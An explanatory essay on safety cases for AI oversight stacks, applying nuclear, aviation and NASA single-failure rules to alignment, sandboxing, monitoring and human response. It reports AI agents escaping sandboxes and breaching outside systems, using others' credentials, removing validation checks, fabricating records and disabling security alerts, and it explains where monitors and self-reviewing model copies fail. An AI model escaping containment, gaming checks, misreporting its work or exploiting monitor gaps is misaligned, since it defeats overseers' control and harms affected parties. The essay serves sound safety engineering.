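# Safety cases for AI oversight: which failures the safeguards must survive

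## Safety cases and the parts of an AI oversight stack

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers usually write one before a large decision, such as whether to license a reactor. A reviewer then looks for flaws in the case, and the decision-maker, such as a regulator or a company's board, reads both the case and the review. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have been applying the practice to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and by late 2026 OpenAI required a safety case for part of its research. Much of an AI safety case concerns the safeguards (the training, barriers, monitors and people around a model) and what happens when some of them fail.

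### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case. The objective is the claim the developer has to establish, for instance that the risk of some harm stays below a stated level. The arguments give reasons to believe the claim, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, because the reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The claim also has to be about an outcome. Following a design standard or running the best available tests may be good evidence, but the developer still has to explain why it makes the system safe enough.

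For example, a company might want an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and use software by itself) to tidy a database of customer records.

- Claim: the agent will not cause the permanent loss of customer records.
- Scope: this version of the model, this database and this user account, for six months.
- Argument: a permanent loss needs three things to go wrong together. The agent has to issue a command that deletes records it should keep, the database has to accept the command, and the backup has to fail.
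- Evidence: in 2,000 trial tasks the agent issued such a command four times. Its account has no permission to delete, and the database refused all fifty test deletions. Staff restore the backup every month, and the last twelve restorations worked.

With the argument in this form, a reviewer can see which parts to challenge. The claim doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour alone, so four bad commands in 2,000 tasks are less alarming than they would otherwise be. A more serious weakness is that one administrator manages both the account permissions and the backup, so that person's carelessness could undo two of the three protections. Scope also matters, because if the company switches to a newer model, the trial results will describe a system it no longer runs.

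*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a document that begins with development and lasts until the system's retirement. Safety engineers do not treat it as a certificate that someone signs once.

The practice began in Britain. Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction in the UK nuclear industry to 1965. Offshore oil followed after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in the North Sea in 1988. The public inquiry recommended safety cases, and regulations made them compulsory from 1992. Railways and aviation adopted them too. Before safety cases, as Buhl and colleagues explain, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly meant complying with rules about how to design the product. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a firm could obey the rules without examining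 whether its whole system was safe.

### Faults, failures and defence in depth

Safety engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in a part, from a failure, which is the part not doing its job when called on. Suppose that on Monday the administrator in the example mistakenly gives the agent's account permission to delete. The database now has a fault, but nothing has failed, because nobody has tried to delete anything. On Thursday the agent issues a bad delete command. This is the initiating event, the one that calls on the safeguards. The database fails when it accepts the command it should have refused.

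OpenAI had an incident of this kind on 20 September 2026. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reported that a model in training exploited a configuration error to get past its network isolation and gain limited access to the internet. The configuration error was the fault, the model's attempt was the initiating event, and the breakdown of the isolation was the failure. Other safeguards then worked. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

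Defence in depth is the engineering practice of placing several safeguards between an initiating event and the harm it could cause, so that if some fail, others can still prevent, stop or limit the harm. Designers do this because any part may contain an undiscovered fault. A nuclear reactor, for example, has a metal sleeve around the fuel, a steel vessel around the core and a containment building around the vessel, and radioactive material has to get through all three to reach the public. The approach works best when the barriers fail for different reasons, and is much less effective when a single cause can defeat them all.

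An oversight stack is all the safeguards around an AI model in training or in use. Each safeguard is a layer in this defence in depth.

### The layers of the stack

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists four layers in the company's own stack: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Three months earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed three, grouping everything that limits a model's reach under security. Human response is a fifth layer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) rightly treats it as a separate step after the automated ones, since an alarm only helps if someone responds to it. Almost everything public about how these layers perform comes from the company that built them.

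Alignment training acts earliest. It is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight, so that fewer initiating events happen. OpenAI describes this work as improving reward models (the automated judges that score a model's behaviour during training), training models to be honest about their actions, and discouraging them from exploiting weak graders. The layer depends on good behaviour in training carrying over to situations new to the model, which nobody can test exhaustively. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the proxies the company relies on instead: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of training and real use, and auditor agents, which are AI systems that search for ways to make a model misbehave.

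A model may also notice that it is in a test. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, although one might expect a model to behave better when it notices a test. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in production. The tests therefore help show which of two models is safer, but they are a weaker guide to how often either will misbehave, which a safety case would often need to establish.

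When alignment fails, a model can still appear to be working diligently. OpenAI's auditors found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked their progress, and made up replacement records without telling the user. In another case, a user asked an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent thought the instruction also covered monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. Its misreading, a failure in the first layer of the oversight stack, therefore disabled part of another layer.

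Containment, which OpenAI calls sandboxing, limits what a model can reach, whatever it tries to do. The model runs in an isolated environment with few permissions and is connected only to what it needs. This layer relies on ordinary computer security rather than on the model's good behaviour. It needs correct configuration, few services shared between environments, and no forgotten route out. If it fails, the model may be found somewhere it should not be, or there may be no visible sign.

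OpenAI rebuilt this layer after an incident in July 2026, when agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IT之家 reports that OpenAI concluded from the incident that sandboxing alone cannot contain highly capable models. The rebuilt environments have no live internet connection and combine restricted sandboxes with virtual machines (simulated computers that keep workloads separate) and with network and cloud boundaries. In August, OpenAI said it had designed the new network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service would not, by itself, open a way to the internet. The September breach came about a month later, and on the reported facts, one configuration error was enough to cause it. Reviewers should therefore treat a statement of design intent as a claim that still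 needs evidence.

Blocking safeguards stop a particular request, answer or action before it takes effect. For example, a filter can withhold dangerous instructions from a user, and an approval step can refuse a command. Containment limits in advance what is possible, whereas a blocking safeguard evaluates each case as it arrives, using only the information available to it. OpenAI encountered this limit with a model that could work on a task for a long time. Each step looked acceptable on its own, but the sequence led to an outcome that no reviewer would have approved. The company paused internal use of the model and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. A blocking safeguard can fail by letting something harmful pass as routine. It can also fail by refusing legitimate work, which gives users a reason to look for a way around it. OpenAI also observes that a successful block hides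 what the model would have done without it.

Monitoring detects problems and raises an alert. OpenAI's version starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the piece of text a model produces at each step. Anything suspicious goes to a reviewer model, which reads the model's reasoning and tool use, and then to an investigative agent that can read the full transcript. Running only the least compute-intensive check on everything reduces the overhead, but in August OpenAI still put it at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a trained model).

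This layer depends on coverage, and on whether misbehaviour leaves traces that the detectors recognise. Coverage was the weak point before July. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had left some other runs with tools unmonitored. By the autumn, BusinessToday reports, it monitored every frontier reinforcement learning (training by reward) run and evaluation. OpenAI then replayed the recorded activity of the July incident through the expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the system would catch the same incident again, but weaker evidence about the next one, because OpenAI expanded the system with the July incident already in view. A lack of alerts could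 mean either that there was no misbehaviour or that the monitor missed it.

Human response requires someone who receives the alert, understands it, and has both the authority and the means to stop the work. Under the procedure that OpenAI described in August, the monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If a critical security boundary seems to be at stake, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, which is the right default for a safety rule.

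In November OpenAI added a central service called Control Room for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an identification number, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid. A researcher or a monitoring system can stop the job by cancelling its number, which cuts off its access to the model within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself goes down, every request is refused. Engineers call this failing closed, meaning that losing the safeguard stops the work instead of leaving it unprotected.

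If the August time limits still apply, close to an hour could pass between the first suspicion and the decision to stop, and the 35 seconds needed to stop would be about 1% of the total delay. In September, people reacted much faster. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* stresses, detection and stopping are separate steps with a decision in between, and OpenAI has not published independent results for the system or figures on how often it has stopped jobs or acted on false alarms. Human response fails when people are slow, lack authority, or dismiss a true alarm because many earlier ones were false.

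### From training to public release

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and how much the oversight stack relies on each of its five layers changes from stage to stage.

During research, the emphasis is on containment. Strict isolation is necessary because the model is still changing, so evidence about its alignment goes out of date as training proceeds. It is also practical because the work seldom needs a connection to the outside world.

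For internal deployment, people largely remove the main barrier of the research stage to make the model useful. OpenAI's staff may give a model they use for their own work access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. IT之家 reports that the company then relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring, and worries chiefly about models that bypass security restrictions or leak sensitive information.

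Public release brings in users whom the developer does not know. OpenAI's heading for this stage covers both misuse and misalignment at scale. A well-aligned model can still help a user with bad intentions, so filters on requests and answers, which hardly mattered in the laboratory, become important. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations may never appear in internal use but may appear daily after release. Shutting a model down is easier at this stage, however. According to Raj, OpenAI serves its public models from more centralised infrastructure than it uses for research jobs, and it already had the means to take a deployment down.

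The scope of a safety case therefore has to name the stage it covers, because an argument that held for the training run does not carry over to the next stage. For example, the failure of a network barrier during training is a serious event, but that barrier may not exist in internal use, where the corresponding serious event would be a monitor missing a leak.

### How AI developers came to write safety cases

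Two papers introduced safety cases to AI in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, whose definition Feakins and colleagues quote, described a safety case as a reasoned account of why a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting, and noted that six British industries already used the method. Buhl and colleagues compared safety cases with the safety frameworks that AI companies were beginning to publish. A framework is a company's policy for all its frontier models, while a safety case has to show why following that policy keeps one particular system safe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began a research programme on safety cases the same year, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their frameworks.

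The first sketches of safety cases relied little on safeguards. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer treats a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million per year or more. The developer then argues that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. This inability argument is based mainly on tests in which the model fails to do dangerous things. The sketch includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model, after which the developer would have to write a new case. According to the paper, developers of more dangerous systems would have to argue that their safeguards work, or that the model would not use its abilities to cause catastrophe.

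OpenAI reached that point for cyberattacks in August 2026, when it determined that its unreleased model Astra might have crossed the critical threshold in its own risk framework. A developer in that position can no longer base its safety case on the model's lack of capability. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it believed structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company called safety cases an aspirational "north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Raj reports that six weeks later, every OpenAI research job involving agents had to link to an approved safety case. Because the requirement came in so quickly, these documents are probably much less thorough than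 a nuclear regulator would expect, but a written argument that someone has to approve is still more than most research jobs had before.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a similar burden of proof for the whole industry. The Greek outlet InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), reported on 1 December that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability limit. For the first limit, they would look mainly at whether people can still monitor the models. They left open who would enforce the requirement.

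The difficulty in that proposal is deciding what counts as "adequate". In 2026 OpenAI saw a sandbox fail because of a configuration error, an agent turn off security alerts because of a misreading, and acceptable steps combine into a harmful sequence. Nobody knows how to build layers that never fail, so requiring them would forbid every deployment. Nor can any stack survive the loss of all its layers at once. Every safety case for an AI system therefore has to specify which failures, alone or in combination, the stack must survive, and defend that choice.

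## What counts as a single failure

Engineers usually start by requiring that no single failure can cause the harm. Nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight each have such a rule, but they count failures differently, so the same set of oversight safeguards could satisfy one industry's rule and break another's.

### The rules in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight

Appendix A to Part 50 of the US federal energy regulations, as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, defines a single failure in a nuclear plant as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its intended safety functions. The definition continues: "Multiple failures resulting from a single occurrence are considered to be a single failure." If one faulty power supply stops two pumps, the engineer counts one failure, and the plant has to cope without both pumps.

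The single-failure criterion requires a safety system to do its job despite any one such failure in addition to the initiating event. Basic and Vrbanic (2015) describe the method in *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a study for Canada's nuclear regulator. Designers postulate an event, such as a broken coolant pipe. They add every failure that caused the event or follows from it, then assume one more failure in the equipment that has to respond.

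Section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers large aircraft, requires that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. A related rule for aircraft wiring, which appears in CustomsMobile's *System safety*, has the same two requirements. In the guidance in *AC 25.1309-1*, "extremely improbable" means an average probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. Because both requirements apply, a part whose failure alone would bring the aircraft down breaks the rule even if it fails only once in a trillion hours.

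In 2022 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, proposed defining a single failure as any occurrence, or any set of occurrences "that cannot be shown to be independent from each other". The nuclear wording counts two failures as one when they have a common origin, while the FAA's puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that they are independent.

NASA's *Single Failure Tolerance* requires a crewed space system to have "at least single failure tolerance to catastrophic events". The design and safety analysis determines whether the system needs more, and whether a backup should be similar to the original or different in kind. NASA's earlier safety policy for space shuttle payloads set a higher fixed number, requiring that no combination of two failures or operator errors could kill someone or destroy the orbiter.

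The important difference between these rules is whether the event that starts the accident uses up part of the allowance. In the nuclear rule it does not. Aviation and NASA have no such separate category, so the first thing to go wrong is usually the single failure. The agent that tidies customer records shows how much this matters. A permanent loss required a bad delete command, a database that accepted it and a backup that failed. If the company treated that loss as a catastrophe, the rules would require the following:

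| Rule | What the company assumes | What has to prevent the loss |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear | A bad command, plus any one failure | The backup if the database fails, or the database if the backup fails |
| Aviation | Any one failure, such as a bad command | Whatever remains, and a loss by any route must also be extremely improbable |
| NASA today | Any one failure, or more if the analysis requires it | Whatever remains |
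| Shuttle payloads | Any two failures or operator errors | The one remaining protection |

In this example, the nuclear "single" failure is about as demanding as NASA's old rule of two. A safety case that promises single failure tolerance is therefore incomplete unless it defines the starting point from which it counts failures.

The rules also apply to different units. Basic and Vrbanic quote the International Atomic Energy Agency, which applies the criterion to each "safety group", meaning all the equipment that must act after a particular initiating event. NASA applies its requirement to the whole system, including software. For AI, it makes more sense to treat all the layers that respond to a given event as one group than to apply the criterion to every layer separately, which would require two monitors, two sandboxes and two response teams. The analysis should be repeated for each event,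 because a filter on users' requests may be a strong layer against misuse but useless against an agent that leaks data while doing an innocent task.

### The model as initiating event or failed layer

A safety case can count an AI model's misbehaviour either as the event that starts an accident or as the failure of a safeguard. The model is both the source of the danger and, through its alignment training, the first safeguard against it. In a reactor, by contrast, the pipe that breaks is separate from the pumps that respond.

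Suppose the company counts the bad delete command as a failed layer. The initiating event is then an ordinary task in which the agent could go wrong. The bad command is the single failure, and the company may assume that everything else works, so the database rejects the command and the records are safe. The company could therefore cancel its backups and still meet the rule.

If the company instead counts the command as the initiating event, the alignment failure is part of that event, and the company has to assume one more failure. If the database accepts the command, only the backup can save the records. The stack therefore needs two working protections besides the model's good behaviour, rather than the one required under the other count.

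The safety case should treat a model's own misbehaviour as the initiating event. In the example, the agent issued four bad commands in 2,000 trial tasks, or about one every ten days at fifty tasks a day. It would be odd to count something the staff expect that often as the single additional failure. The nuclear method supports this treatment, because failures that cause the initiating event are considered part of it and do not count as the additional failure.

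A developer could object that this rule gives no credit for better alignment, since a model that misbehaves once in a million tasks would face the same requirement as one that misbehaves once in 500. This is a real drawback. Giving that credit would require an estimate of how often the initiating event happens, which a fixed rule doesn't use. It would be a mistake to give it by counting alignment as a layer that still works after the model has misbehaved.

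In misuse, by contrast, the initiating event is a user's request for help with a crime, and the model's refusal is a safeguard. If the model complies, that can be the single failure, and a separate filter has to stop the answer without failing for the same reason. If one misleading request deceives both the model and the filter, that counts as one failure under the nuclear definition, and the stack needs another safeguard. A safety case for a public release therefore has to count the same model in both ways, once for each kind of event.

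A safety case has to specify the harm before anyone can count failures, as OpenAI's incident of September 2026 illustrates. The isolation failed, but monitoring and human response worked. If the harm is damage to somebody else's computers, the safeguards survived the initiating event and one failure, as the nuclear rule requires. If the harm is any unauthorised access to the internet, the safeguards failed, because the isolation was the only barrier against it.

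OpenAI's case, in which an agent misread a user's instruction and disabled security alerts, is worse. The misreading was the initiating event and the loss of the alerts was a consequence of it, so the reviewer still has to assume one more failure. If the isolation fails, the agent is no longer contained and no alert reaches the people who could stop it. The best remedy is to put the alert settings where the agent cannot change them. The misreading would still be an initiating event, but it would no longer disable the alerts.

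### One model in several jobs

Monitoring often uses AI models too. A developer might use one copy of a model as the agent, a second to review the agent's actions and a third to investigate anything suspicious. These are three components on an architecture diagram, but whether they count as three in a safety case depends on the cause of the failure.

If a server crash stops the reviewing copy, the other two keep running, so the three copies count as three components for that cause of failure. But they count as one component if the cause is a flaw that all three acquired in training. NASA describes the software version of this problem as the "most insidious failure mode", in which every instance of the same program meets the same unexpected condition and the redundant computers all fail together.

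The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Non-Random Failures* records a long-standing concern about plants that use the same sensors or components both to control the reactor and to protect it. A wrong reading from a shared sensor may lead the control system to cause a problem that the protection system doesn't detect. Likewise, if an agent is reviewed by a copy of itself and wrongly believes that an action is harmless, the copy may well agree.

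The definition matters because nobody can yet list the flaws in a large model. Under the nuclear wording, a developer could argue that no one has identified an occurrence that would defeat all three copies. That argument would not be enough under the FAA's wording, because the developer would have to show that the copies fail independently. The FAA's version is better for AI because shared training is a good reason to suspect shared flaws, and the developer has the evidence.

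How failures are counted affects which safeguards a developer needs. For example, an agent might run in a sandbox while two copies of it act as reviewer and investigator. If all three count as separate components, the safeguards appear to survive both the agent's misbehaviour and a sandbox failure, because two monitors remain. Counting them as one component accounts for the risk that the flaw behind the agent's misbehaviour has also disabled both monitors, in which case a sandbox failure would leave no safeguard. The developer then needs at least one more protection that doesn't depend on that model, such as a fixed limit on what the agent's account can do.

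Using three different models would help, but they wouldn't necessarily count as three separate safeguards. In OpenAI's monitoring chain, the later models receive only what the small detectors pass on, so one missed detection can defeat the whole chain. The later models would count as backups only if they also examined some activity that the detectors had not flagged.

### Configuration errors and human error

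Suppose an engineer writes a wrong network setting into a template, and the company uses the template to create 1,000 sandboxes. For failure tolerance, this counts as one failure because a single mistake misconfigured every sandbox, even though a security team might record 1,000 misconfigured machines. The company therefore can't count the sandboxes as backups for one another.

The same reasoning applies across layers. If the template also determines where the monitoring logs go, one wrong line may both open the network and stop the alerts. The safety case has to treat the loss of both layers as a single failure. In the records example, the administrator in charge of both the permissions and the backup could cause such a failure, and the next bad command would then destroy records. The company fails under the nuclear rule. It passes the aviation rule's single-failure condition, because the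 administrator's mistake does no harm until the agent also errs, but it would still fail the probability condition because the agent errs so often.

NASA gives the example of two backup systems that differ in every other way but have power cables running through the same conduit, so that cutting the conduit disables both. It also warns about manual control that relies on part of the faulty software it is supposed to override. A stop button for an AI agent has the same defect if the command must pass through a service the agent can alter. To find such connections, a reviewer can list, for each setting, password, account and shared service, every layer that would stop working if it were wrong.

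Configuration errors are usually human errors, and a safety case must specify whether human errors count as failures. The shuttle payload rule counted an operator's error the same as a broken part. An analysis limited to equipment would assume that the administrator sets the permissions correctly and that the person on call takes the alert seriously. That is far too generous for AI, because human response is a whole layer of the stack. If the reviewer has to assume that the person on call dismisses a true alarm, a monitor that only sends alerts will not prevent the harm. The stack then needs either a second person who receives the alert independently or an automatic stop.

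Two mistakes by two people normally count as two failures. They count as one if both people followed the same wrong instructions, or if the second person copied the first's approval. Requiring two signatures therefore adds less protection than it seems to, unless the second person checks the work.

### Passive barriers, outages and recovery

Nuclear engineers distinguish active components, such as a pump that has to start, from passive ones, such as a pipe that only has to stay intact. Under Appendix A, designers assume that an active component fails while the passive ones work, and then separately that a passive component fails while the active ones work. The international standard that Basic and Vrbanic quote lets designers leave out a passive failure if they have high confidence that it is very unlikely and that the initiating event would not affect the component's function.

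A sandbox probably should not get the exemption for passive components, even though it raises no alarms and makes no decisions. OpenAI's September incident is a good reason to think that sandbox failures are too likely for the exemption. The condition about the initiating event is even harder to meet, because a capable model may search its sandbox for weak points, a threat that a pipe does not face. The exemption is easier to justify for a computer with no network hardware than for one whose isolation depends on software settings.

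NASA also exempts some parts from failure tolerance, including a spacecraft's main structure and the walls of its pressure vessels, because adding a second hull would be impractical. Engineers must instead follow approved standards and build in margins, such as making a wall stronger than the expected load requires. Alignment training has no comparable standard or margin, so a developer can't use this exemption to rely on alignment alone. NASA's treatment of software supports the same conclusion. NASA requires careful software development but doesn't accept it as a substitute for controlling a hazard. At most, careful development can help justify a formal waiver, which must address a specific hazard.

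A safeguard can also fail by acting when it shouldn't, which the international standard calls a "spurious action" and counts as a failure. In OpenAI's research, a false alarm that stops a job wastes some work but leaves things safe. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records, however, could do harm. A developer therefore has to show that stopping is safe before treating a fail-closed system as harmless.

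Maintenance can temporarily remove a protection. Suppose a stack has exactly two protections besides alignment, and the company takes its monitor offline for a day to install a new version. A single failure of the remaining protection could then let the harm through. The company can build a third protection, pause the agent during the work, or accept the weaker stack for a limited time. Nuclear plants have explicit rules for the last option. Basic and Vrbanic describe operating limits that specify the minimum equipment that must be working, what staff have to do when it is not, and how long they may take. An AI safety case needs similar limits for retraining a monitor or replacing a reviewer model. OpenAI's Control Room has the strictest version, because research jobs lose access to their model whenever the service is down.

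The nuclear criterion also assumes that any failure that tests could not reveal has already happened. In the records example, the company can count on its backup only because staff test it every month by restoring it.

Recovery can also count as failure tolerance. Under NASA's guidance, a system with no redundancy is tolerant of a software failure if it can recover before the catastrophe would occur. In OpenAI's replay of the July 2026 incident, the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, so a response within an hour would have been early enough. If an agent can delete a database in seconds, a one-hour response is too slow to prevent the deletion, and only the backup counts as recovery. NASA uses the term "blackout zones" for the phases of a flight in which no recovery is fast enough. A safety case for an AI agent should identify the agent's blackout zones,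 such as the moment when it gets permission to make a payment that nobody can reverse.

### The case for and against a fixed rule

A fixed rule is attractive mainly because it needs no probabilities. A reviewer can remove one component at a time on paper and check whether the harm follows. In *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, credited this method with exposing weaknesses systematically and producing generally robust designs. Avoiding probabilities is even more useful for AI, because nobody knows how often a monitor will miss a kind of misbehaviour it has never encountered. A fixed rule is also hard to argue away. A developer under pressure to release a model may produce an optimistic failure rate, but under the rule that rate makes no difference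 if one failure is enough to cause the harm.

The main objection to a rule against single points of failure is that the number of failures needed to cause harm is a poor measure of risk. Suppose two independent filters each miss one harmful request in ten, so together they miss one in a hundred, while a single barrier misses one in a million. The rule accepts the two filters and rejects the barrier, although the filters let through 10,000 times as many harmful requests.

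The advisory committee found from experience in nuclear power that redundancy alone might not deal with shared causes, several independent failures, lost support systems or multiple human errors. The NRC had to add separate rules for particular combinations, including the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant and the failure of a reactor to shut down when it should. The committee also found that some of the redundancy the criterion required achieved very little. When the NRC's staff removed redundancy from different systems in their risk models, the frequency of core damage rose sharply in some cases and hardly changed in others, with the effect varying by a factor of about 100.

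Extra parts can also do harm. Basic and Vrbanic warn that overly conservative assumptions can impose constraints that make components less reliable. In an AI system, a second monitor may double the number of false alarms, and tired staff may start to dismiss real alarms.

In 2005, the NRC's staff considered three alternatives to continuing to adjust the single-failure criterion case by case. The first would have used estimated frequencies to decide which sequences of failures a designer must consider, so that a likely double failure could be included and a negligibly likely single failure excluded. The second would have kept the criterion but required less redundancy for equipment of low safety significance. The third and most ambitious would have set a reliability target for each safety function, with more redundancy and diversity against frequent events and less against rare ones. In principle,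 this would have suited AI well, since models make frequent mistakes. But it depended on measuring reliability, and the staff had not worked out what would count as missing a target. They recommended none of the three, and the committee agreed that choosing one would be premature.

In 2006 the NRC made this work part of its early plans for a new set of reactor rules, called Part 53. The final version, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), took effect on 29 April 2026. Applicants can choose it instead of the older rules, and it doesn't require the single-failure criterion. NRC's *Part 53* explains that the criterion doesn't account for how much a component matters to the overall risk. The new framework relies instead on risk evaluations, defence in depth and performance monitoring.

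In Part 53, the NRC dropped the rule for individual components but still forbids total reliance on one layer. According to the text in CustomsMobile's *Defense in depth*, the safety analysis may not rely exclusively on a single engineered feature, human action or programme of controls, "no matter how robust". Lexaris, another site that republishes legislation, reproduces a definition of defence in depth that requires at least two independent and redundant layers. Applied to an AI stack, this requirement would rule out a safety case based only on alignment or only on a sandbox.

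The NRC has since proposed changing the older rules as well. According to *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the same advisory committee, initiating events with a frequency of at least one in 10,000 per reactor-year would still get the traditional conservative analysis. Events between that level and one in a million would get a more realistic one. For these rarer events, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) would let designers assume that all equipment works unless the initiating event itself disables it. The NRC planned to publish the final rule in December 2026.

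This is how a developer could eventually get credit for alignment. If a model's dangerous misbehaviour were rare enough, its safety case could stop assuming a further failure on top of it. But the NRC's thresholds apply to the upper end of the uncertainty range, so a low best estimate would not be enough without a great deal of evidence. The advisory committee supported the proposal but warned that removing prescriptive rules could introduce new vulnerabilities. It was particularly cautious about new reactor designs, which have little operating experience. AI agents have even less, and their developers replace them every few months.

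For now, AI developers should treat a fixed rule as a minimum: they should assume that the model misbehaves and that one further failure occurs, along with everything it disables, and show that the harm still doesn't happen. They may assume more failures if analysis supports it, as in NASA's version of the rule, but they shouldn't assume fewer until someone can measure the failure rates.

Developers can partly make up for the rule's omission of double failures by listing the combinations that worry them. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has text that does this for the stability of aircraft whose flight controls help prevent dangerous vibration. It lists the failure of any two hydraulic systems, the failure of any two electrical systems, and any single failure together with a probable hydraulic or electrical one. An AI developer could start its own list with a misconfigured sandbox combined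 with a dismissed alert, since OpenAI has already had a misconfigured sandbox and a tired reviewer could plausibly dismiss an alert.

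## How the severity of harm sets the number of safeguards

A rule that only counts failures treats an agent that could waste an afternoon's work the same as one that could shut down a power grid. Engineers in aviation and in the process industries (oil, gas and chemicals) start instead with the harm a failure could cause. They decide how often they could tolerate that harm and estimate how often it would happen with no safeguards. The gap between the two frequencies determines how much protection the system needs.

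The analysis has six steps:

1. Name the harm precisely enough that people would agree on whether it had happened.
2. Assign it to a severity class, which is a band of harm such as major or catastrophic.
3. Set a tolerable frequency for that class.
4. Estimate how often initiating events will call on the safeguards.
5. Divide the frequency of initiating events by the tolerable frequency. The result is the risk reduction that the safeguards have to achieve together.
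6. Allocate that reduction to individual layers, adding layers until the total is enough.

### Severity classes in aviation

Aviation's scale is unusually explicit. The current rule comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), and the accompanying guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, gives a tolerable frequency for each class of failure condition (a state of the aircraft that one or more failures produce). Conditions with no effect on safety have no limit. The other four classes do:

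| Severity class | Typical effect | Tolerable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
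| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

The frequency limit for each class is 100 times lower than for the class before it. The FAA treats the limits as orders of magnitude, so it may accept a calculated frequency up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic condition. It doesn't require a calculation for a minor condition. A calculation alone is generally not enough for a catastrophic condition because the analysis is so uncertain. The ban on single failures also applies.

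An AI company should limit how often a harm may happen across its whole deployment, because an hourly limit allows more harm as the company runs more copies of an agent. Suppose the company tolerates a certain harm once in 10 million hours of operation. One agent running day and night works 8,760 hours a year, so the company would expect the harm about once in 1,100 years. If it ran 10,000 copies, it would expect the harm almost nine times a year, although each copy would still meet the hourly limit. The FAA averages risk over all the hours that every aircraft of a type will fly. For its most severe class, it also has something similar to a limit for the whole fleet, since a catastrophic condition is supposed to be so rare that nobody expects it during the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type.

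Different routes to the same harm also have to share one limit. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance on preventing accidents at fuel depots, lists two ways analysts have got this wrong. Some applied the limit for all hazards to a single event, and some incorrectly divided a limit between several tanks. If a company tolerates one leak of customer data in 1,000 years and an agent could cause such a leak in five unrelated ways, each way can cause, on average, only one leak in 5,000 years.

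### Estimating the initiating events

In the same fuel-storage guidance, the analyst finds the initiating events by writing the hazardous event at the top of a page and repeatedly asking "how?" until each cause is specific enough to estimate its frequency. The analyst does this for normal operation, start-up, shutdown, maintenance and abnormal conditions, and considers equipment failures, loss of services such as electricity, human failures and outside events.

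This diagram leaves out safeguards to keep the reasoning simple and to expose causes for which no safeguard exists. For AI, leaving them out also helps a company avoid counting their protection twice. The frequency of initiating events should include all attempts, even those that something stopped. If a company recorded two leaks in a year and used two as this frequency, it would include only the attempts that got past the safeguards. Multiplying that number by the safeguards' failure probabilities would then count their protection again.

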